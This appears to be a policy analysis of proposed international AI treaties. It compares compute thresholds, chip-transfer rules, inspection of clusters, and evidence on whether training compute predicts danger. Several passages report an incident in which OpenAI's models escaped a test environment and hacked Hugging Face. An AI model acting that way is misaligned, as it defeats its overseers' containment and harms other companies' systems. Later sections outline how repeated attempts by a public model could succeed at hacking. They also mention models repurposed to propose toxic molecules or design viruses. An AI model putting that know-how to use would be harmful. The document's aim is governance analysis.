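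The cap of 10²⁷ FLOP also covers running a model, because Aguirre applies it to all the compute behind an output. An agent trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and left to build on its own results at the maximum speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would use up the remaining half of its allowance in 58 days, unless a person significantly changed its input along the way. Aguirre would also excuse developers from the strictest liability for harm if their systems stayed within a tenth of each cap, or 10²⁶ FLOP and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

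A limit in plain FLOP/s does not specify a number format. Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with roughly 1,000 H100s or 100 of NVIDIA's later B200 chips, which would make a B200 ten times as fast as an H100. That is about right if the B200 uses 4-bit arithmetic and the H100 uses 16-bit. In the same format, the B200 is about 2.3 times as fast, so the limit equals about 440 B200s. Aguirre wants a standards organisation to write detailed counting rules, which could settle the question, while MIRI settles it in the treaty itself by using TPP.

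### Selling chips and the machines that make them

The hardware limits do little if chips can leave the countries that follow them. Article VI of the MIRI draft therefore sets different rules for transfers depending on the type of goods and whether the recipient has joined the agreement.

| Goods | Within or between member states | To non-members |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Tracked, with approval presumed | Denial presumed |
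| Equipment for making AI chips | Case by case, with the Executive Council's consensus | Denial presumed |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | No restriction | Only with authorisation and tracking |

Under a presumption of approval, the technical body agrees to a sale unless it finds a reason to refuse. Governments must still give it at least 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, even within one country. For non-members, the presumption is refusal, so a seller would need an exceptional case.

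Scher and colleagues propose controlling chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips because an AI chip typically lasts a few years, while a factory can produce chips for many more. They worry that a state might join the agreement, build its own chip industry with imported machines, and then withdraw. The Executive Council would therefore assess the risks of withdrawal and of diversion to other users before each transfer.

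The rule also covers transfers within a country, so American and Chinese toolmakers would each need the other country's consent to supply AI chip factories at home. China has been building its own supply chain in response to American export controls, so this may be among the hardest clauses for it to accept.

Many of the same machines also make processors for phones, and the draft does not restrict equipment for those chips among members. A factory could buy a machine for phone chips and later use it to make AI chips. Inspectors would have to watch for this, and the draft lets them monitor any plant that could make AI chips, even if it does not yet do so.

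The last row of the table is very broad because the draft defines advanced chips as those made with 28-nanometre technology or better. The 28-nanometre process has been in use since about 2011 and is common in cars and household electronics. The draft does not specify whether chips inside finished products count. If they do, member states would need authorisation to sell phones to non-members.

These rules resemble the trade rules for the chemical schedules, which also favour members over outsiders. Unlike the schedules, which list only chemicals, MIRI's strictest rule for trade among members concerns machinery. Outsiders could still get some access to AI by renting chips in member states over the internet, since inspectors would be monitoring those chips anyway. Scher and colleagues say that members could ban this too.

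The Executive Council may also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit would let owners replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses, without building up a stock that a state could use to rush toward superintelligence after leaving the agreement. If chips last five years, replacing the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 would take about 3.2 million a year. The draft does not specify whether the limit would apply to the number of chips or to their computing power. If it applied to the number of chips, owners could replace every H100 with a B200 and more than double their computing power without exceeding it. If the technical body cannot track a factory's output, the factory must stop making AI chips until it can.

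Another clause requires inspectors to follow every new AI chip from the factory until it is installed in a declared covered cluster. Read literally, it would prevent a university from buying eight new chips for its own laboratory, although the university could legally own them. But the commentary mentions only a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, which suggests that Scher and colleagues expect some chips to reach small owners.

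### Gaming cards

Consumer graphics cards can reach the limit for less money than 16 H100s. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card from 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700, or 0.42 H100-equivalents. One or two of these cards are well below the limit, but 38 exceed it and would cost around $76,000 at the launch price of about $2,000 each. They would train a large model less efficiently than H100s, because each has only 32 GB of memory and the links between them are slower.

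The definition of AI chips includes graphics processors and may extend to other hardware that people can adapt for AI. A gaming café or shop warehouse with 40 graphics cards would therefore be a covered cluster, because the chips are in the same place. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition to an annex, where negotiators could exempt cards in separate gaming computers. Exempting all gaming cards would be risky, since a developer could then buy thousands of them.

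Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster that exceeds the speed limit and could train or run AI. They deliberately avoid distinguishing AI chips from other chips when defining these clusters. The transfer rules do require that distinction, because they treat AI chips differently from other advanced chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could recognise AI chips by their specialised circuits for multiplying tables of numbers and their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory. The RTX 5090 has the circuits but uses a different kind of memory. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis of enforcement and call for further research on whether such cards could be used to break an agreement.

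### Chips with more than one use

A covered cluster that only runs existing models could quickly switch to training new ones. The MIRI draft lets the technical body restrict the hardware to prevent this. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could have the owner install slower cables. The cluster could then still answer users' questions but would be poorly suited to training. The technical body could also cap the chips' speed or the rate at which they read their memory. If no available method gives enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off.

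Supercomputers that forecast the weather or simulate physics raise a similar problem, because they often contain the same kinds of chips. These simulations usually need 64-bit numbers, while AI training works well with 16 bits or fewer. The draft therefore allows restrictions on number formats, though these would disadvantage scientists who use AI in their simulations. Under the draft, states should also avoid housing AI chips alongside unrelated computers, because separating them would make monitoring easier. Scher and colleagues admit that this may not be worth the inconvenience, since many data centres mix the two.

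Military and intelligence agencies would object most. Their data centres may exceed 16 H100-equivalents and have nothing to do with AI, but an inspector cannot confirm what the chips are used for without some form of access. The draft permits more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues recognise that other states may see this as unfair. This exception would also give a government a reason to call a site sensitive if it had something to hide there.

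### Faster chips in smaller boxes

Because the hardware limits are fixed speeds, it takes fewer chips of each new generation to reach them. A standard server with eight H100s reaches half of MIRI's limit. A server with eight B200s has about 18 H100-equivalents and more than 1,400 GB of memory, so it is a covered cluster on its own. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 chips of the same generation, has about 180 H100-equivalents. One rack would need a licence under *A Narrow Path*, and six would exceed Aguirre's lower limit.

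An owner can reach the memory limit first. NVIDIA's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB, so an owner could keep 16 H100s unsupervised but only nine H200s. However, extra memory is also useful to people who only run models.

As prices fall, more owners will exceed the threshold. Aguirre cites a study that found the cost of a given level of computing performance falling by about 30 per cent a year. If that continued, the $500,000 cluster of 2025 would cost about $84,000 after five years and $14,000 after ten. Aguirre acknowledges that fixed limits would eventually apply to individual chips. The MIRI draft's restrictions on chip research would slow the fall in prices, so its promise to spare hobbyists depends on how well those restrictions work.

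## How existing models are used to set the boundaries

Nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous model would need, so drafters who want a number usually start from existing models. Many people have used these models and no catastrophe has followed, so other models trained with the same amount of compute and the same methods should be about as safe. A limit at that amount keeps developers within a range people have experience with. A somewhat lower limit leaves room for errors in the estimate and for new methods that get more out of the same compute.

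Scher and colleagues openly rely on this argument. Since nobody can test a model before it exists, they use the performance of existing models to judge how much compute appears safe with the methods of mid-2025. They also argue that uncertainty is a reason to set the limit low, because setting it too high would do so much harm. This second argument would support a low limit even if nobody had trained a large model yet.

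### MIRI's reference models

MIRI's ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, a little below the compute used to train three models that were near the state of the art in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a version of V3 trained further to reason through problems step by step, took about 4 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴.

DeepSeek published V3's design, so anyone can check the first figure. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

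6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Post-training turned V3 into R1. If R1's total really rounds to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, this took at least 2 × 10²³ FLOP, twice MIRI's separate limit on post-training.

The figure for gpt-oss-120B is less certain. OpenAI reported 2.1 million hours of H100 time, so the total depends on the utilisation and number format assumed. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the total is 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 16-bit arithmetic or 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 8-bit. Both estimates are above MIRI's limit.

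Scher and colleagues say their limit leaves "some breathing room and a buffer against algorithmic progress", but the buffer is thin. If methods improve threefold each year, the rate they cite, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match DeepSeek-V3 after one year and gpt-oss-120B after about a year and a half. They expect some of this improvement to happen before any agreement takes effect, and their restrictions on research are meant to stop the rest.

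How cautious the limit looks also depends on which models it is compared with. All three reference models have public weights and were fairly cheap to train. Epoch AI's estimates from 2025 put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. MIRI's limit is a third of DeepSeek-V3's compute, a twentieth of GPT-4's and a five-hundredth of Grok 4's. This puts it slightly below the efficient open models of 2025 and far below the largest closed ones. Scher and colleagues had good reason to prefer open models, since few companies publish enough for a confident estimate, but readers who see only those three would underestimate how much the ban covers.

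Many start-ups could also afford a training run that reaches the limit. Under MIRI's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and half the chip's peak speed, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 hours of H100 time. At $2 to $3 an hour, a common rental price in 2025, that costs between $560,000 and $840,000. The ban would therefore apply to far more companies than the few that build the largest models.

For the lower threshold, Scher and colleagues say that models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far appeared innocuous. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens takes about that much compute. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about thirty times as much. The evidence for this threshold is better than the evidence for the ban, because developers have been training such small models for years and anyone can study them.

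### Limits above the frontier

Not every draft explains its threshold by comparison with existing models. Miotti's treaty text names no model as a reference and calls both of its thresholds "imperfect proxies". He set his ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023, when GPT-4 had already used about twenty times as much.

Other proposals from those years set higher limits. Scholefield and colleagues report that PauseAI would regulate models above 10²⁵ FLOP and any model that developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4. Bilge's treaty would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The ban starts just above the estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so the laboratory could have trained a model of that size but not one much larger.

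*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* set their bans much higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. *Keep the Future Human* proposes that governments manage the powerful systems that already exist, so it has no reason to ban the models of 2025. A high cap is also much easier to introduce, because no company would have had to withdraw a product. In the paper's example, the US executive branch first asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The request would cover companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. Companies operating in the United States would also register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP with a regulator.

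Experience with existing models cannot justify a limit of this kind. When Aguirre proposed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, nobody was known to have trained a model with that much compute, so there was no safety record. The safety of models just below the cap would depend on the licensing authority recognising dangerous runs in the supervised tier and refusing to license them.

### Thresholds already in law

Legislators have also used existing models as reference points. When negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, the European Commission said that the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. That threshold still applies.

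President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That was about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, so the order targeted the next generation of models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's legislature adopted the same figure in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and again in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. Large developers whose models exceed the threshold must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

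Treaty drafters can cite these laws as precedents for using training compute as a legal trigger, but the laws give little support for the drafts' specific thresholds. MIRI's draft would require approval for a training run a thousand times smaller than one that the EU presumes risky, and ten thousand times smaller than one that SB 53 covers. Setting a threshold too low would also have more serious consequences in a treaty, because it would ban the work of some harmless companies rather than burden them with paperwork.

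In 2026, people in California debated whether a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was too high. That summer, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to the incident. OpenAI had opposed the law but then asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November, the governor's office announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compares California's law with the frontier AI laws that New York and Illinois have passed.

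### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

For the most capable models, drafters have had to rely on outside estimates of training compute. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published rare evidence of how accurate those estimates are. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

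On the same day, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP on its own could miss capable models, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do and so has more models between the two figures.

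Anthropic gave an upper bound that applies to "most" models, without saying which ones. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, and noted that Anthropic's figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov, an informed outsider who has to estimate the size of closed models from chip specifications and the prices companies charge, then revised his figures in a reply.

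Nesov had assumed that the models in the Claude Opus 4 series had about 650 billion active parameters and that Anthropic trained them on 120 tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens. The standard formula then gives

6 × (6.5 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

After the disclosure he guessed 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

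Together, these seemingly modest changes cut the estimate by about three quarters. The number of parameters enters the formula twice because a larger model also gets more training tokens. The first estimate would put the models above SB 53's threshold, and the second would put them below it.

Nesov also observed that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He assumes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and guesses that the run the company has postponed to January 2027 will use 1.5 × 10²⁷.

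The table shows which models each draft's ban would have stopped if it had been in force when training began. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are Epoch AI's, and those for Claude are Nesov's guesses. The other figures come from data published by the models' developers or from MIRI's draft.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Ban above 10²⁴ (MIRI, Miotti) | Ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵ (Bilge) | Ban above 10²⁷ (*A Narrow Path*, Aguirre) |
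|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10²⁴ | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10²⁴ | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4 × 10²⁵ | Stopped | Stopped | Allowed |
| Claude Opus 4 series | 7 × 10²⁵ | Stopped | Stopped | Allowed |
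| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 3 × 10²⁶ | Stopped | Stopped | Allowed |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Stopped | Stopped | Allowed |
| Anthropic's postponed run | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

"Allowed" means only that the ban would not have applied. Most of these models would have needed a licence or approval, and under Bilge's treaty only the joint laboratory could have trained any of them. DeepSeek-V3 might also have fallen outside Miotti's ban, because DeepSeek trained it mostly in 8-bit arithmetic. Converting its operations to Miotti's 32-bit unit would reduce the total to about 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

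Errors in the estimates barely affect the column for MIRI's ban. Even if Nesov's figure for the Opus 4 series were ten times too high, those models would still be far above 10²⁴ FLOP. A practical advantage of a very low limit is that regulators can tell the largest models are illegal without accurate figures for them. Errors matter much more for a cap close to the frontier. Anthropic's postponed run would be legal under the 10²⁷ cap if Nesov's guess were only 50 per cent too high.

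Kaplan's disclosure weakens the case for the 10²⁷ cap in particular. In 2025 the cap seemed to leave the largest developers room to double their training compute. It now appears that a company can lead the field with less than a tenth of the compute the cap allows. That company could train models with ten times the compute of most 2026 Claude models, using 2026 methods or better, before the ban applied. If McCandlish is right about why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident, models well under the cap have already broken into another company's systems.

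Aguirre's counting rules would make his cap somewhat stricter than it looks. For a distilled model, he adds the training compute of the larger model it learned from. A model of 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP distilled from one of 3 × 10²⁶ would count as about 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still little more than a third of the limit.

backslashN was more worried about developers who are not at the frontier. If leading models need less compute than people thought, a smaller and unmonitored cluster might soon be enough to train a dangerous one. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities take. If Fable 5 needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods have since cut that to a third, an equivalent model still needs 10²⁶. On MIRI's largest unsupervised cluster, such a run would take about 200 years. On a cluster just under the speed at which Aguirre's remote permissions begin, it would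 take a little over three. So the disclosure is a much bigger problem for plans that leave large clusters unsupervised than for MIRI's.

### How much a good record proves

By MIRI's count, between 50 and 100 models were above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and none had caused a catastrophe. This record is weak statistical evidence about rare events. If each model is an independent trial with the same chance of causing a catastrophe, then after 100 trials without one, that chance could still be as high as 3 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. After 50 trials, it could be 6 per cent. If the chance were 3 per cent, the probability of at least one catastrophe among another 100 models would be about 95 per cent.

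Models are not really independent trials. A new model that closely resembles an old one should behave much like it, and people have used the old one many times. The record is therefore stronger evidence about close copies than the calculation suggests, and weaker evidence about anything new. This is a reason for MIRI to combine its limit with a whitelist of training methods, since experience with 2025 models is a fair guide to a run of the same size only if the developer also uses 2025 methods.

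A model with fixed weights can become more capable as people learn how to use it. Miotti's treaty mentions new prompting techniques as one reason dangerous systems will need less compute over time. MIRI's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting because prompting does not change a model's parameters. A limit based on what people could do with a model in 2025 may therefore be too high for the same model in 2027.

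The limit also depends on when it is negotiated. Suppose diplomats met in December 2026, took the Claude Opus 4 series as their reference and kept MIRI's margin of one third. Using Nesov's revised figure, they would set the ban at about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 24 times higher than MIRI did. But methods have improved since 2025, so each operation now yields more capability and the limit ought to be lower. Negotiators who always refer to the latest models will raise the limit each time a larger one turns out to be harmless. They can avoid this by fixing the reference models once, but then each year the limit will fall further behind the models companies sell and become harder to accept.

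Governments would also have to agree on what counts as harmless. The Hugging Face incident was not a catastrophe, so a government that wanted a high limit could argue that experience had shown the models involved to be harmless. One that wanted a low limit could cite the same incident as evidence that they were not.

### Setting a limit below what already exists

Even a threshold that only triggers duties meets resistance if it is low. A draft federal bill circulating in Congress in October 2026 treated models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. In a post carried by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has served as President Trump's adviser on AI, attributed the draft to Anthropic and objected that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable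 if they applied only to true frontier companies. MIRI's threshold for a complete ban is 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the draft bill.

Scher and colleagues answer that states have accepted limits below their existing arsenals before. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to deploy at most 6,000 nuclear warheads on at most 1,600 intercontinental missiles and bombers. Each side had to phase out more than 4,000 warheads to comply. Scher and colleagues add that numerical limits are common in arms control because they prevent disputes over what vaguer terms mean.

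The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is closer to a limit on training. It capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, three years after the United States had conducted one of nearly 5 megatons. The cap made it harder to develop new large warheads but let both countries keep those they had already tested, much as MIRI would ban new training runs and leave existing models in use. The two governments could not measure each other's tests exactly, so they agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Disputes over verification still kept the treaty from entering into force until 1990. A limit on training compute would face a similar problem, since two estimates of the same run, both made in good faith, can differ by a factor of two.

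The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the precedent for destroying things that states had already paid for. It listed the warships to be scrapped by name, so signatories could not dispute which ones exceeded the limit. It limited new battleships to 35,000 tons but let Britain keep HMS *Hood*, which displaced more than 41,000. For cruisers, the negotiators chose a limit of 10,000 tons, slightly above the largest that Britain had recently built, and all five signatories then built cruisers up to that size. AI developers might likewise train models up to a cap set above the frontier, because each would know how large a model its rivals are allowed to train.

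In these treaties, each government knew roughly what it and its rival were giving up, because ships and missiles are hard to hide and both sides had counted them for years. Nobody outside the companies has a comparable list of AI models. Anthropic accepted a competitive disadvantage, as McCandlish acknowledged, to publish a single upper bound for most of one year's models. To scrap models by name, or even to agree on which models a limit should fall below, negotiators would need exact figures from every major developer, including those in China.

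## Whether training compute tracks danger

A compute limit in FLOP is useful only if the number of operations used to train a model is a fair guide to the harm it could do. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error usually makes the model more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. Researchers have measured the effect of compute on prediction error precisely, but they know much less about which capabilities come with a given error, and even less about which of those capabilities lead to harm.

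### What scaling laws predict

Researchers call the prediction error the loss. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its overall loss L is the average over a long text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

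L = 1.69 + 406.4 / P⁰·³⁴ + 410.7 / D⁰·²⁸

P and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. The constant 1.69 represents the unpredictability of text, which training cannot remove. Later researchers corrected the constants but kept the form of the equation. For a developer who divides compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.14 at 10²² FLOP, 1.91 at 10²⁴ and 1.80 at 10²⁶. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the loss above 1.69.

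Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is easier to picture. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. By the formula, perplexity is 8.5 at MIRI's lower threshold, 6.8 at its ban threshold and 6.0 at the threshold in California's SB 53. These figures don't show when a model becomes able to write working malware. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level.

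### A filter and a ban

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the fullest defence of compute as a legal trigger. They argued that it correlates with capability and risk, that developers and regulators can calculate it before training starts, and that outsiders can verify it. They judged the alternatives worse. Scholefield and colleagues report that Heim and Koessler found model architecture hard to quantify, saw no objective way to measure training data quality, and preferred compute to parameter count because it is easier to monitor.

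Heim and Koessler recommended using compute thresholds to identify models for notification, testing and risk assessment. They warned against using compute alone to decide what restrictions to impose, which is what a ban above a fixed number of FLOP does.

Suppose 200 models cross a threshold in one year, and five of them are dangerous. If the threshold works as a filter, evaluators test all 200, stop the five and clear the other 195, whose developers are delayed by a few weeks. If it works as a ban, nobody trains any of the 200, so nobody learns which would have been harmless. Testing corrects only the mistake of flagging harmless models. If a sixth dangerous model falls just below the threshold, evaluators will not examine it under either rule.

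A compute threshold is useful as a filter if dangerous models are noticeably more common above it than below it. A ban meant to prevent a catastrophe needs a stronger link between compute and danger, because it fails if even one model below the threshold can cause a catastrophe. Its drafters have to know how capable a model the most efficient developer could train with a given amount of compute, and the average developer's performance hardly matters. The MIRI draft reduces this problem by placing a supervised tier directly below the ban, so an unnoticed danger would have to come from its free tier, from unreported training or from a model that already exists.

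### Small models that beat large ones

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) argued that compute is a poor guide to risk even when used as a filter. She wrote that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities emerge at which scale. Scholefield and colleagues add that scaling laws are observed regularities, and no deeper theory guarantees that they will continue.

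Among Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a model from 2023 that the much smaller Llama 3 8B surpassed a year later. Falcon's developers trained 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama's 8 billion on 15 trillion:

Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Under MIRI's thresholds, Falcon, the weaker model, would be illegal, while the stronger one would need only approval. But the comparison counts less against a compute threshold than the models' sizes suggest. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute, because developers train small models on far more text.

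A case from 2025 shows the same pattern. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The smallest model in Alibaba's 2025 Qwen3 family scored about 53 per cent before post-training. It has 0.6 billion parameters, about a three-hundredth as many as GPT-3. Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under half of GPT-3's total. Some of its lead may come from exam questions that had leaked onto the internet by then.

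Drafters can respond by setting the limit low enough to leave a margin for more efficient developers, as MIRI does. A low limit may also stay effective for longer than the pace of progress at the leading companies suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little or even do harm in small training runs, and become useful only in large ones. In an example with made-up numbers, sparse models are 1.1 times as efficient as dense ones at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A fourfold gain reported at the frontier therefore doesn't show that developers could get the same gain under a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

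The efficiency gains themselves come from research, which also takes compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in methods is proportional to

(research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research compute)⁰·⁴⁵

If AI systems multiplied a company's research labour by ten while its compute for experiments stayed the same, progress would speed up about 3.5 times. It would speed up ten times if that compute also grew tenfold. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours restricting research compute. Per-run thresholds don't do this, because a company can run thousands of small experiments that each fall in the free tier. MIRI's draft instead restricts the research itself, which is much more intrusive.

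### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Since late 2024, developers have made models much more capable through reinforcement learning, which can take little extra compute. DeepSeek-V3 solved 39 per cent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and 80 per cent after the further training that turned it into R1. MIRI's rounded figure for R1 implies that this further training added between 6 and 36 per cent to V3's training compute. By the scaling formula, the same increase in V3's original training compute would have lowered its loss by less than 0.5 per cent.

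Models from the larger American developers also improved with little change in loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which scored 127 and 149 with roughly equal loss, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

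The MIRI draft and SB 53 both require the count of training operations to include post-training. But the count treats all operations alike, and an operation in reinforcement learning may add far more capability than one in pre-training. The MIRI draft addresses this with a separate limit on post-training, which is low enough that it would have prohibited the training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1.

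Distillation can improve a model without reaching the separate limit. In *s1*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 worked solutions written by one of Google's reasoning models. Its score on the same AIME problems rose from 27 to 50 per cent. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unsupervised. Even at full speed, the chips could have performed at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in that time, about a four-hundredth of the amount that would need approval.

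DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on models of the same size. The model trained on R1's solutions scored 73 per cent on the AIME, while the one trained with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47 per cent. Distillation also took less compute.

Distillation spreads an existing capability to people with little compute, but someone has to build the strong model first. Under a halt, distillation would not by itself take them much beyond the best model they can copy from. It is therefore a serious problem for a licensing regime with a high cap, in which a company may legally build a very capable model and others might then copy it with little compute. It is less serious for MIRI's halt, as long as existing models are safe enough for everyone to have. Aguirre's rule of adding the larger model's compute to the copy's total would cover distillation in principle, but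 an inspector would have to prove where 1,000 worked solutions came from.

### Compute spent after training

A model can also do better on a task if its user lets it run for longer. Muennighoff's team raised their model's score from 50 to 57 per cent by preventing it from ending its reasoning early. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview version of o3 on visual puzzles. The model solved 76 per cent of them at the lower of two compute settings and 88 per cent with 172 times as much compute, although its training compute was the same in both tests.

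Repeated attempts are the simplest way to turn inference into capability. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, and the user can recognise a success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have an 87 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Repeated attempts suit hacking because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, whereas someone trying to make a pathogen would need a laboratory to check each answer.

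The number of attempts depends on the hardware. The public weights of DeepSeek-R1 take up about 670 GB in 8-bit format, so they fit on the largest cluster that MIRI's proposal would leave unsupervised, which has 16 H100s. Generating each token takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. Even at a tenth of the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for training, the cluster would generate about 21,000 tokens per second, enough for roughly 90,000 attempts a day at 20,000 tokens each. An attack that works once in 10,000 tries would be almost certain to succeed within a day.

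Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether thresholds should count the compute used to run a model after training. Adding it to the model's training total would be impractical, since the total would keep growing for as long as anyone used the model. The drafts that address the problem do so through hardware. Aguirre would cap the speed of inference. MIRI's inspectors would know where the large clusters are but would not limit what existing models do there. Neither measure covers an attacker who has 16 chips, a model that is already public, and the patience to run it slowly.

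### Narrow models

Some models could help cause mass casualties without being generally intelligent. In 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reversed the settings of a drug-discovery model so that it searched for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX, which is in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The researchers made none of them, and turning a molecule on the list into a weapon would take much more work.

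In 2025, a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford University used two genome models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete viruses that infect bacteria. Of the nearly 300 designs they built and tested, 16 worked. The standard formula puts Evo 1's training compute at roughly 10²² FLOP, the bottom of MIRI's supervised tier. These viruses are harmless to people, and Evo's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. The amount of compute would not have stopped a less careful team from including them.

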